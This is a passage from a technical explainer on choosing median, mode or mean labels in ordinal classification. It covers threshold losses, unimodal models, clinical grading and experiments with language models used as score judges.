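Another common failure occurs when the training labels and the reference labels have different definitions. Suppose a model learned from grades by individual specialists, but the hospital compares its labels with the rounded mean of three specialists' grades. For one image, each specialist independently gives label 1 with probability 0.55, label 2 with probability 0.25 and label 3 with probability 0.20. The distribution of each possible reference label is then:

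| Reference label | 1 | 2 | 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist's grade | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Rounded mean of three | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 2 |
| Median of three | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 1 |

A forecast that is exactly right for one specialist leads to label 1. But when the target is the rounded mean, label 1 has an expected error of 0.64 steps, compared with 0.43 for label 2.

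The last row shows that taking the median of the three grades doesn't cause this problem. If each specialist is more likely than not to answer "yes" at a threshold, then a majority of three independent specialists is also more likely than not to answer "yes". The median label therefore stays the same for any odd number of specialists, although the probabilities become more extreme. This argument depends on having the correct probabilities for each image. It can fail if the forecast is only an average over images that differ, because the specialists' grades then tend to agree more than the forecast suggests.

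The most reliable remedy is to recalibrate and test against the label that the hospital will use. If each image has several grades, training can use the share of specialists who chose each label. In *Classifying Phonotrauma Severity from Vocal Fold Images with Soft Ordinal Regression* (2025), which grades damage to the vocal folds, models trained on these shares were better calibrated against the ratings of several annotators than models trained on a single label per image. The comparison measured calibration only for the most probable grade, so a hospital that issues median labels would still need to check its column medians.

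## Training a model to output the median label directly

The median label depends only on which side of 1/2 each F_k is on, so a model that only needs to output labels could learn only which side each true cumulative probability is on. Below, G_k is conditional on the whole input.

### One score and K − 1 cut-points

The usual model for this task computes one number for each case, the *score* s. It compares s with K − 1 ordered *cut-points*, c_1 to c_(K−1), which are the same for every case. The label is 1 plus the number of cut-points below the score. If the cut-points are −1, 0.5, 2 and 3, a photograph with a score of 1.2 gets label 3.

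The *margin* at threshold k is m_k = c_k − s. The model predicts that the label is k or lower if the margin is zero or more, and above k if it is negative. Because the cut-points are in order, these predictions can't contradict each other. A more flexible model computes each margin with its own function of the input, as long as the margins stay in order.

### A training loss with a term for every threshold

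Absolute error itself is a poor training target, because it changes only when a margin changes sign. Pedregosa and colleagues add that minimising it can be NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Most methods therefore replace the count of wrong answers with a penalty φ(t) that shrinks as the margin t in favour of the right answer grows. The *all-threshold loss* for a case with true label y adds up the penalties:

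φ(−m_1) + … + φ(−m_(y−1)) + φ(m_y) + … + φ(m_(K−1))

Two common penalties are the *hinge*, max(0, 1 − t), and the *logistic* penalty, log(1 + e^(−t)).

Suppose labels 1, 2 and 3 have true probabilities 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, so the mode is 1 and the median is 2. The table gives the hinge version of the all-threshold loss for three pairs of margins. The last column uses the *immediate-threshold loss*, which keeps only the penalties at the one or two thresholds next to the true label.

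| Margins m_1, m_2 | Label | All-threshold loss if the true label is 1, 2, 3 | Expected all-threshold loss | Expected immediate-threshold loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 2, 4 | 1.60 | **1.10** |
| −1, 1 | 2 | 2, 0, 2 | **1.40** | 1.40 |
| −1, −1 | 3 | 4, 2, 0 | 2.40 | 1.50 |

No other margins give a lower value in either of the last two columns. At these margins the all-threshold loss is exactly twice the absolute error, so it leads to the median. The immediate-threshold loss is twice the zero-one loss, so it leads to the mode. The two losses are easy to confuse because their hinge versions are both called "support vector ordinal regression", with "implicit constraints" for the all-threshold version and "explicit constraints" for the version that uses only the nearest thresholds.

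### Consistency and the slope at zero

A training loss is *consistent* for absolute error if every model that minimises its expected value also has the lowest possible expected absolute error, whatever the true distribution. With enough data, minimising such a loss should lead to the Bayes rule. The definition assumes the model can choose its margins freely for each input, and doesn't cover how fast the predicted labels improve as the data grow.

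For the all-threshold loss, the expected penalty at threshold k is

G_k·φ(m_k) + (1 − G_k)·φ(−m_k)

At m_k = 0, the slope of the expected penalty is (2G_k − 1)·φ′(0). If φ′(0) is negative, the expected penalty falls as the margin moves from zero towards the correct side. If φ is also convex, meaning its slope never decreases, the minimum must lie on that side. Pedregosa and colleagues prove that, for convex φ, the all-threshold loss is consistent if and only if φ has a single, negative slope at zero.

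The hinge meets the condition because its kink is at 1, but the penalty max(0, −t) fails because its kink is at 0. The expected penalty is lowest at a margin of zero for every G_k strictly between 0 and 1, so the answer is "yes" even for a threshold with a G_k of 0.01.

Pedregosa and colleagues also work out what several other training losses lead to:

| Training loss | Loss it is consistent for | What its minimum reveals |
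|---|---|---|
| All-threshold, hinge | absolute error | the side of 1/2 for each G_k |
| All-threshold, logistic | absolute error | every G_k |
| Logarithmic score of a cut-point model with logistic or normal noise | absolute error | every G_k |
| Absolute difference between the label and a predicted number, which is then rounded | absolute error | a median |
| Immediate-threshold, hinge | zero-one loss | the most probable label |
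| Squared difference between the label and a predicted number, which is then rounded | squared error | the mean |

With the logistic penalty, the best margin is log(G_k/(1 − G_k)), so a model trained this way still estimates the probabilities. Only the hinge penalty and the absolute difference avoid estimating them.

The third row doesn't apply to skewed noise, where comparing the score with the cut-points can give the wrong label. Under the complementary log-log model, for example, this comparison gives the lowest label with F_k of at least 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63.

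For the all-threshold loss, Pedregosa and colleagues also bound the excess risk by the excess training loss, which is the expected training loss minus its lowest possible value:

- hinge: excess risk ≤ excess training loss
- logistic: excess risk ≤ √(2(K − 1) × excess training loss)

On a five-label scale, an excess training loss of 0.02 guarantees an excess risk of at most 0.02 steps with the hinge and 0.40 steps with the logistic penalty. This comparison overstates the hinge's advantage, because the hinge's best margins jump from −1 to 1 wherever G_k crosses 1/2, and a model whose margins vary smoothly will have difficulty getting within 0.02 of the minimum loss.

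### What a single score gives up

These proofs assume that each margin can vary freely, but in a cut-point model the gaps between margins are the same for every input. Pedregosa and colleagues show that two of the losses, the logistic all-threshold loss and the logarithmic score with logistic noise, still lead to the best labels if the ratio of the odds G_k/(1 − G_k) at neighbouring thresholds is the same for every input. They call this condition very stringent.

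A small example shows what can go wrong without it. With the logistic all-threshold loss and fixed cut-points, setting the slope with respect to the score to zero gives

fitted F_1 + … + fitted F_(K−1) = G_1 + … + G_(K−1)

The right-hand side is K minus the mean label, so two inputs with the same mean get the same score and the same label, even if their medians differ. Suppose that half of all cases have true probabilities of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20 for labels 1, 2 and 3, and the other half have 0.40, 0.55 and 0.05. Both means are 1.65, but the medians are 1 and 2. The best fit gives every case an F_1 of 0.475 and an F_2 of 0.875, so all cases get label 2. This raises the expected absolute error for the first half by 0.10 steps per case, and more data will not correct it.

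One remedy is to use a separate function for each margin. Another is to train a model to predict a single number by minimizing its absolute difference from the label, then round the prediction. For each input, the number that minimizes the expected difference is a median of the label's distribution, so this method keeps its guarantee even though it has only one score.

In Yamasaki's 2026 experiments with 25 to 800 training cases, models restricted to one score did poorly overall, especially with the larger training sets.

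### Weighted yes-or-no questions

The all-threshold loss turns each training case into K − 1 yes-or-no examples, so methods for two labels apply directly. Losses other than absolute error need different weights on the thresholds. Pedregosa and colleagues cover every loss that depends only on the number of steps between the predicted and true labels and never falls as that number rises. A threshold's weight is the extra loss from crossing it. Counting outwards from the true label, the weights are 1, 1, 1 and so on for absolute error, 1, 3, 5 and so on for squared error, and 1, 0, 0 and so on for zero-one loss.

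With the weights for squared error, the same distribution of 0.55, 0.25, 0.20 gives a different answer at threshold 1. "Yes" has a weight of 0.55 and "no" has 0.25 × 1 + 0.20 × 3 = 0.85, so the answer changes to "no". The answer at threshold 2 is still "yes", so the label is 2, which is the mean, 1.65, rounded to the nearest label.

Pedregosa and colleagues compared this squared-error version, using the hinge penalty and a linear score, with ordinary least squares with rounding on nine datasets. The hinge version had lower squared error on seven, but the difference was statistically significant on only three. They didn't measure absolute error, so the experiment isn't evidence about median labels.

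Also in 2017, Fathony, Bashiri and Ziebart proposed an adversarial method that doesn't require choosing a penalty. They train the model to minimize expected absolute error against an opponent that can replace the training labels with any distribution that matches certain statistics of the training data. The opponent does best by splitting the probability equally between two labels, since that makes the error hardest to avoid. The resulting loss is also consistent for absolute error.

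### Forecasts with a single peak

More recent work requires the forecast probabilities to rise to one peak and then fall, to try to get better labels from small datasets. The models still estimate probabilities and then take the median. With 25 training cases and five labels, chance alone produces peaks and dips in the observed frequencies, and the restriction prevents a model from learning them as an unrestricted model might.

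Yamasaki (2025), in *Approximately Unimodal Likelihood Models for Ordinal Regression*, relaxes the restriction by mixing two forecasts:

(1 − r) × single-peaked forecast + r × unrestricted forecast

To get the single-peaked part, a network produces K increasing numbers, squares them, and gives the highest probability to the label with the smallest square. Separate validation data determine r.

Yamasaki compared the mixture with other models on 24 datasets. Training sets ranged from 25 to 800 cases, except for three collections of face photographs labelled by age, where they ranged from 1,250 to 40,000. The table counts the datasets on which each side had a significantly lower absolute error.

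| Mixture against | Smallest training sets | Largest training sets |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted model | 20 wins, 0 losses | 1 win, 5 losses |
| Strictly single-peaked model | 3 wins, 0 losses | 7 wins, 0 losses |
| Cut-point model with one score | 6 wins, 0 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses |

The restricted model's advantage over the unrestricted one had nearly disappeared by 200 training cases (10,000 for the photographs), when it won three comparisons and lost two. This is good evidence that the restriction helps when data are scarce, and that a team with thousands of graded images gains little from it.

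Wrongly assuming that a distribution has a single peak can also move the median. If the earlier satisfaction forecast of 0.35, 0.05, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.25 gives the true probabilities, the single-peaked distribution with the best expected logarithmic score assigns 0.35 to label 1 and 0.1625 to each of the others. Its median label is 2, but the true median label is 4. Predicting 2 instead of 4 adds 0.30 steps to the expected error, and a strictly single-peaked model will make this mistake however much data it has. A mixture can avoid it with a large enough r, although Yamasaki notes that a large r also removes most of the benefit.

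In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction*, Haas and Hüllermeier (2025) suggest that the assumption may suit labels that divide a continuous quantity into bands, such as age groups, but call it rather arbitrary for labels that record an assessor's judgement. Even for age, it holds only approximately. In the three face collections, which have 26 to 55 age labels, fewer than 1% of the estimated distributions had exactly one peak, though most were close to having one.

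One can add a penalty for extra peaks to the training loss instead of changing the model. In the 2026 paper, Yamasaki found that earlier such penalties also flatten the forecast. If the true probabilities are 0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, one of these penalties has an expected value of 0.16 for the correct forecast and zero for a forecast of 0.2 for every label. This flattening, like a high temperature, can pull the median label towards the middle of the scale. Yamasaki's replacement measures the forecast's distance to the nearest single-peaked distribution, so it is zero for every forecast with one peak.

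The flattening sometimes helped with very little data. With 25 training cases, an earlier penalty combined with the mixture model had the best average rank on the logarithmic score. The new penalty did better with 50 or more cases, but it is slow. On one dataset with 800 training cases, it raised the average training time of an unrestricted model from 17 to 634 seconds.

### Choosing between labels and probabilities

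Direct training doesn't need calibrated probabilities, and a clinic can check the labels against the median of the true labels in each column of a confusion matrix. But a hinge model doesn't estimate the error for each patient. A score close to a cut-point suggests doubt about that threshold, but doesn't show how many steps off the label is likely to be. The clinic can measure the average error on test cases, but that isn't a reliable way to decide which photographs a specialist should check.

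A directly trained model is also trained for one loss. If the clinic decides that grading too low is four times as bad as grading too high, it has to retrain the model with four times the penalty for a wrong "yes". With probabilities, it can change the cut-off or correct for a new mix of grades without retraining.

Some models output numbers that look like probabilities but aren't. This can happen when the training loss is the average distance to the true label, weighted by the forecast probabilities, because its expected value is lowest when the forecast puts all its probability on a median. Haas and Hüllermeier give the example of three equally likely labels, for which this loss is lowest when the forecast puts all its probability on the middle one. That label does minimize the expected absolute error, but the forecast implies an average error of zero when the actual average is two thirds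 of a step.

Evidence on which approach makes smaller errors is mostly indirect. Haas and Hüllermeier compared training losses on 23 tabular datasets, choosing the label with the lowest expected absolute error under each forecast. Four kinds of model trained on the logarithmic score had average errors of 0.470 to 0.521 steps. Models trained on the ranked probability score averaged 0.471, and those trained on a loss based on quadratic weighted kappa averaged 0.537. All the models output probabilities, so the experiment doesn't test the hinge approach. Haas and Hüllermeier also didn't tune the models, and the choice of learning method mattered about as much as the choice of loss.

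In the same experiments, models trained on the logarithmic score were better at identifying the cases they were likely to get wrong. Haas and Hüllermeier attribute this to losses designed for ordered labels favouring single-peaked forecasts. That explanation is less convincing for the ranked probability score, which is strictly proper, so the true distribution gets the best expected score whatever its shape. Models trained on the ranked probability score were also the best calibrated in the comparison.

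Direct training has no general theoretical advantage either, since under a margin condition, rules that estimate probabilities first can learn as fast as the problem allows. Estimating the probabilities is therefore the better default for most clinics, because probabilities have more uses. Direct training is worth trying when the loss is unlikely to change and nobody needs an error estimate for individual cases. The clinic can then choose between the two methods by comparing their absolute errors on its own test cases.

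## What experiments show about median, mode and mean labels

The median label is guaranteed to have the lowest expected absolute error only when the probabilities are good enough, and a fitted model's probabilities are never exactly right. Experiments can show whether the median label still has lower error than the mode and mean labels in practice.

### Median against mode on five data sources

Delgado applied both rules to the same forecasts and compared their average absolute errors. The data came from five sources:

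| Source | Cases | What the label records | Number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | 5,381 | opinion of government action on poverty | 3 |
| Wine tastings | 72 | a judge's rating | 5 |
| Hungarian heart patients | 294 | severity of coronary artery disease | 5 |
| Parkinson's disease | 5,875 voice recordings of 42 people | two symptom scores, cut into bands | 4, 5 and 6 |
| Canadian election study | 2,231 | importance of religion | 4 |

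Each of the two Parkinson's scores was cut into bands in three ways, so these recordings provide six of the ten prediction tasks.

Delgado used four modelling procedures. The first two fit cut-point models with various *links*, which set the assumed shape of the noise around the hidden score. The third is the ordinal forest, which averages many decision trees and uses the order of the labels. The fourth is an ordinary random forest with only three trees. In each case Delgado split the data at random into ten parts, fitted the model on nine and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until each part had been the test set. Delgado then compared the ten pairs of errors with a signed-rank test and counted a p-value below 0.10 as significant.

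| Procedure | Comparisons | Significant for the median | Significant for the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal regression, 5 links | 40 | 35 | 0 |
| Cumulative link models, 5 links and 4 ways of spacing the cut-points | 110 | over 80 | 0 |
| Ordinal forests, 5 settings, 3 tasks | 15 | 10 | 2 |
| Three-tree random forests, tuned for accuracy or absolute error | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The comparisons exclude fits that failed to converge, 10 in the first procedure and 90 in the second. With the logistic link, the first procedure gave a significant result on nine of the ten tasks, all favouring the median. In 18 of the first procedure's 40 comparisons, the median had the lower error on all ten test sets, which gives the smallest possible p-value, 1/1,024.

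The direction of the effect is therefore clear, but there is less independent evidence than the number of results suggests. Delgado calculates that nine out of nine would happen by chance with probability (1/2)^9, or about 0.002, which assumes that the tasks are independent. But six of the ten tasks use the same recordings. If each of the five sources counted once, a perfect record would have a probability of (1/2)^5, or about 0.03. The first two procedures also overlap, because one of the four ways of spacing the cut-points gives the same kind of model as the first procedure.

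The 20 results from three-tree forests are weaker evidence for the median than their perfect record suggests. Forests usually set each label's probability to the share of trees that vote for it. If these forests did, a label with two or more votes would have a probability of at least 2/3 and be both the mode and the median, so the two rules could differ only when the trees voted for three different labels. All three labels would then tie for the mode, and the median would be the middle one. The results would therefore show only that the middle label is better than whichever one the tie-break selects.

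On the Parkinson's and Canadian data, the ordinal forests predicted every test label correctly, so the two rules never differed. Perfect accuracy is hard to believe when predicting something such as how important religion is to a voter from province, education and a few other answers. Some information about the labels may have leaked into the forecasts. The Parkinson's data have a known source of milder leakage, because each person contributed about 140 recordings and a random split puts the same person in both the training and the test data. This may make the probabilities look more accurate than they would for a new patient.

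Delgado shows the size of the differences only in box plots, and small p-values don't imply large reductions in error. A median label that reduces the error by 0.01 steps in every test set gives the same p-value as one that reduces it by 0.5.

### The wine exception

The two results in favour of the mode come from ordinal forests on the wine data, with p-values of 0.050 and 0.091. The count in Delgado's summary table and the detailed results in the appendix both show these two favouring the mode, although the table's caption says that all significant results favour the median.

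Chance is a plausible explanation. Each test set contains only seven or eight tastings, so moving one label by one step can change the average error by about 0.13 steps. The five settings are small variations of one method on the same 72 cases, so two significant results provide little more evidence than one would. Neither p-value is below 0.05.

If the mode's advantage is real, the forecasts must be miscalibrated, because no rule that sees only an auto-calibrated forecast can beat the median on average. One possibility is that the forests' forecasts were too flat, since a forest fitted to about 65 tastings may spread its probability too widely. As with a high temperature, this can move the median but not the mode. Here is an invented example:

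| Label | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| True distribution | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |

The forecast's mode is 1 and its median is 2. Under the true distribution, the expected error is 0.60 steps for label 1 and 0.80 for label 2, so the mode is better.

On the same tastings, three of the five ordinal regression models significantly favoured the median. This suggests that the forests' result came from their forecasts or from chance, rather than from something unusual about wine ratings. Delgado didn't measure calibration, and 72 cases would be too few to tell these explanations apart.

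### A simulation in which forecasts contain no information

Delgado also simulated forecasts for scales of three to six labels. Each forecast was a set of random numbers between 0 and 1, adjusted very slightly to avoid ties and then rescaled to add up to 1. Delgado fixed the true label in advance and counted how often each rule came closer to it. The median did better when the true label was near the middle of the scale, and its advantage was larger when the forecast probabilities were more even.

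The difficulty is that Delgado draws the forecasts independently of the true label, so they contain no information about it. With three labels, we can work out the average errors exactly, apart from the effect of the tiny adjustment:

| True label | Mode | Median | Always label 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The mode is equally likely to be any of the three labels, while the median is label 2 in two thirds of the forecasts. The median does better than the mode only because it is more often the middle label, and always answering 2, whatever the forecast, would do better still.

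The true label has no influence on these forecasts, so the median and mode agree equally often whatever it is. Frequent agreement therefore doesn't explain why the gap narrows at the ends of the scale, though Delgado suggests it does. With three labels, the two rules agree in two thirds of cases. In the remaining third, when the true label is 1, the median is always one step off, and the mode is right half the time and two steps off the other half, so their average errors are equal.

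A more informative simulation would draw each true label from its forecast, so that the forecasts are auto-calibrated. With three labels, the median's mean absolute error would then be about 0.045 steps lower than the mode's. In Delgado's design, the difference is 0.11 steps if the three true labels are equally frequent. Flattening or sharpening the auto-calibrated forecasts before applying the rules would then show how much miscalibration the median can tolerate.

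### Does the predicted error identify the difficult cases?

A clinic might use the median label's predicted error to decide which cases a specialist should check. Haas and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty quantification in ordinal classification*, tested this use on 23 public datasets. They trained tree-based models with the logarithmic score and picked the best label for each of zero-one, absolute and squared loss. They then removed test cases from most to least uncertain and measured how quickly the total error fell. A score of 1 means the order was as good as possible, and 0 means it was no better than random.

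For absolute error, ranking cases by predicted absolute error scored higher than ranking them by the probability of the top label on 22 of the 23 datasets, though the improvement was often small. The score rose from 0.35 to 0.43 on a dataset of car fuel consumption, but only from 0.348 to 0.356 on the larger of two wine datasets.

Haas and Hüllermeier also found that the predicted absolute error gave identical scores to a measure of disagreement that social scientists use for survey answers. The survey measure is the lowest expected absolute error multiplied by 2/(K − 1), so both put the cases in the same order.

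The variance of the forecast did better than the predicted absolute error on 17 of the 23 datasets, even though the aim was to reduce absolute error. With auto-calibrated forecasts, no measure computed from the forecast could give a better order on average than the predicted absolute error. The result is therefore a sign, though not proof, that the models' probabilities were somewhat wrong. The differences are mostly small compared with the variation between test sets.

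The experiment used a different rule for each loss, so it doesn't show how much worse the mode or the rounded mean would have been under absolute error.

### Language models that score text

Many developers use language models to grade answers, for example on a scale from 1 to 9. The model assigns a probability to each score, so it produces an ordinal forecast. Users often keep only the most probable score. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared several ways of turning these probabilities into a single score.

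The experiments used pairs of texts for which people had said which one was better, rather than texts with known correct scores. RewardBench and MT-Bench are public collections of such pairs. The language model scored each text separately, and the text with the higher score counted as its prediction. A correct prediction earned one point and a tie earned half a point. The table gives the percentage of available points earned by two of the four models tested, when they scored texts without first writing out their reasoning.

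| Model and collection | Scale | Mode | Median | Rounded mean | Unrounded mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 1–9 | 84.0 | 84.6 | 85.2 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 1–9 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 1–9 | 72.2 | 73.6 | 75.0 | 79.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 1–9 | 71.9 | 73.9 | 75.0 | 81.5 |
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 1–99 | 81.7 | 85.2 | 86.5 | 86.7 |
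| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 1–99 | 78.4 | 81.5 | 82.7 | 82.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 1–99 | 72.0 | 76.5 | 78.5 | 79.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 1–99 | 75.1 | 80.1 | 80.7 | 81.3 |

The unrounded mean is best in every row, mostly because it avoids ties. On the 1–9 scale, GPT-4o gave both texts the same most probable score in 17% of RewardBench pairs. The unrounded mean earned 72% of the points on those pairs, whereas a tie earns 50%. This adds 0.17 × 22, or about 3.7 points, which is nearly all of the 4-point gap between mode and mean. For Llama, the same calculation gives 6.7 points of the 7.1-point gap. Someone who must issue a whole-number label can't use this advantage.

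Among the whole-number rules, the median did better than the mode in seven of the eight rows, and the rounded mean did at least as well as the median in all eight. Ties also affect this comparison. On the 1–99 scale, the rounded mean tied in 3% of GPT-4o's RewardBench pairs, the median in 9% and the mode in 20%. This ranking is good evidence about which rule best preserves small differences between texts, but little evidence about which rule is closest to a correct score, because a judge that graded every text two steps too high would still pick the same winner in most pairs.

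With Llama on MT-Bench and the 1–9 scale, using the lowest score with a cumulative probability of at least 1% gave 79.2 points, compared with 73.9 for the median. But such a low quantile would usually be a poor estimate of the correct score under absolute error.

Wang and colleagues also asked the models to write a short explanation before the score. This made the forecasts much narrower, which leaves less room for the median, mode and mean to differ. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, the average standard deviation was 0.31 steps on the 1–9 scale with an explanation and 0.82 without one.

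The explanations often made the predictions worse. Leaving out the explanations raised the result on RewardBench, averaged over the four models, by 6.5 points for the unrounded mean and by 1.4 for the mode. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to the model settling on one line of reasoning, so that its score no longer reflects its initial uncertainty. This fits the idea that explanations made the models overconfident, but nobody compared the score probabilities with correct scores. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

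In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) asked models to score on a finer scale, took the mean and converted it back to the original scale. They also changed how the models compared two texts directly. With a large Llama model, the share of pairs in which the scores contradicted the direct comparison fell from 23.3% to 14.9%. Equal scores count as a contradiction whenever the direct comparison has a winner, so part of the drop may again come from fewer ties. They did not report absolute error, arguing that the share of correct winners separates the methods more sharply.

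### Most probable level against rounded mean

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compare whole-number grades with grades from human raters. They tested TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. They asked each question in two formats, Choice and Score, and took the most probable level from Choice and the rounded mean from Score. The table gives the percentage of grades that exactly matched the human label, with significantly better results in bold.

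| Material | Jev, mode | Jev, rounded mean | Decider, mode | Decider, rounded mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner essays (ELLIPSE) | 13.4 | **15.3** | 47.1 | **51.0** |
| Single dialogue turns (FED-Turn) | 56.2 | **66.7** | 50.1 | 48.0 |
| Whole dialogues (FED-Dialogue) | 48.6 | **51.6** | 41.1 | 37.8 |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 48.6 | 44.4 | **63.1** | 55.3 |
| Long answers (LFQA) | 68.7 | 69.7 | 69.5 | 71.7 |
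| Replies about a topic (USR-TC) | 62.0 | **66.2** | 60.6 | **69.4** |
| Replies in character (USR-PC) | 56.4 | 55.0 | **57.8** | 48.9 |

The rounded mean was significantly better on four of the seven sets for Jev and never significantly worse. For the Decider it was better on two and worse on two. One of the sets where it was worse is HelpSteer2, whose labels were part of the Decider's training data.

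Jev's better results for the rounded mean may come from the question format rather than the rule. The two formats produced separate forecasts, and Choice offered the answer "cannot assess / not applicable", which Score did not. The results therefore do not necessarily contradict the theory that the mode has the highest exact accuracy when the probabilities are right. If both rules had used the same forecast, a real advantage for the rounded mean would show that the most probable level was often not the most frequent one.

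The human labels also favour the rounded mean, because each label is itself a rounded mean of several raters' grades. For the essays, 46.8% of these means fell exactly halfway between two levels, and Rao and Callison-Burch rounded them up. When they rounded them down instead, the order of the two rules reversed, with the Decider's mode matching 62.3% of the labels and its rounded mean 61.8%.

On the essays, a consistent bias mattered far more than the choice of rule. Jev's most probable level was too low for 86.1% of the grades and too high for only 0.5%, with an average absolute error of 1.26 levels. Raising every grade by one level increased exact matches from 13.4% to 50.4%, and we calculate from these figures that it would reduce the average absolute error to about 0.53 levels. Rao and Callison-Burch chose this shift on the same essays, so the gain on new essays might be smaller. Checking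 the median true grade for each issued grade would still have revealed most of the bias. The same shift slightly reduced the Decider's accuracy, so the bias was specific to the model and not a feature of the essays alone.

### Tested and untested predictions

Taken together, these experiments test some predictions of the theory much better than others:

| Prediction | Evidence from these experiments |
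|---|---|
| With good enough probabilities, the median has a lower absolute error than the mode | supported by most of Delgado's results, without a measure of calibration |
| The predicted absolute error helps to find cases with large errors | supported, but the variance often did better |
| With correct probabilities, the mode has the highest exact accuracy | unclear, because the rules used different forecasts |
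| With correct probabilities, the rounded mean has the lowest squared error | not tested |
| The median can lose to the mode when probabilities are wrong, and recalibration removes this disadvantage | one possible case, the wine forests, but no test of recalibration |
| Threshold calibration can leave swap regret | not tested on real data |

The main gap in the experimental evidence is how calibration relates to absolute error. Haas and Hüllermeier's comparison of training losses measured both, but used only one rule for choosing the label.

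A direct test could compare the saving that the forecasts predict from using the median label instead of the mode with the actual saving. The predicted saving is the mode's predicted error minus the median's, averaged over all cases, and the actual saving is the same calculation with actual errors. In the invented example of a forecast that is too flat, the predicted saving is 0.30 steps, but the actual saving is −0.20. A large gap would show that errors in the probabilities affect the choice between the two rules, and repeating the comparison after recalibration would show how much of the loss can be recovered. Delgado's code and data are public, so this test could start with the same models.
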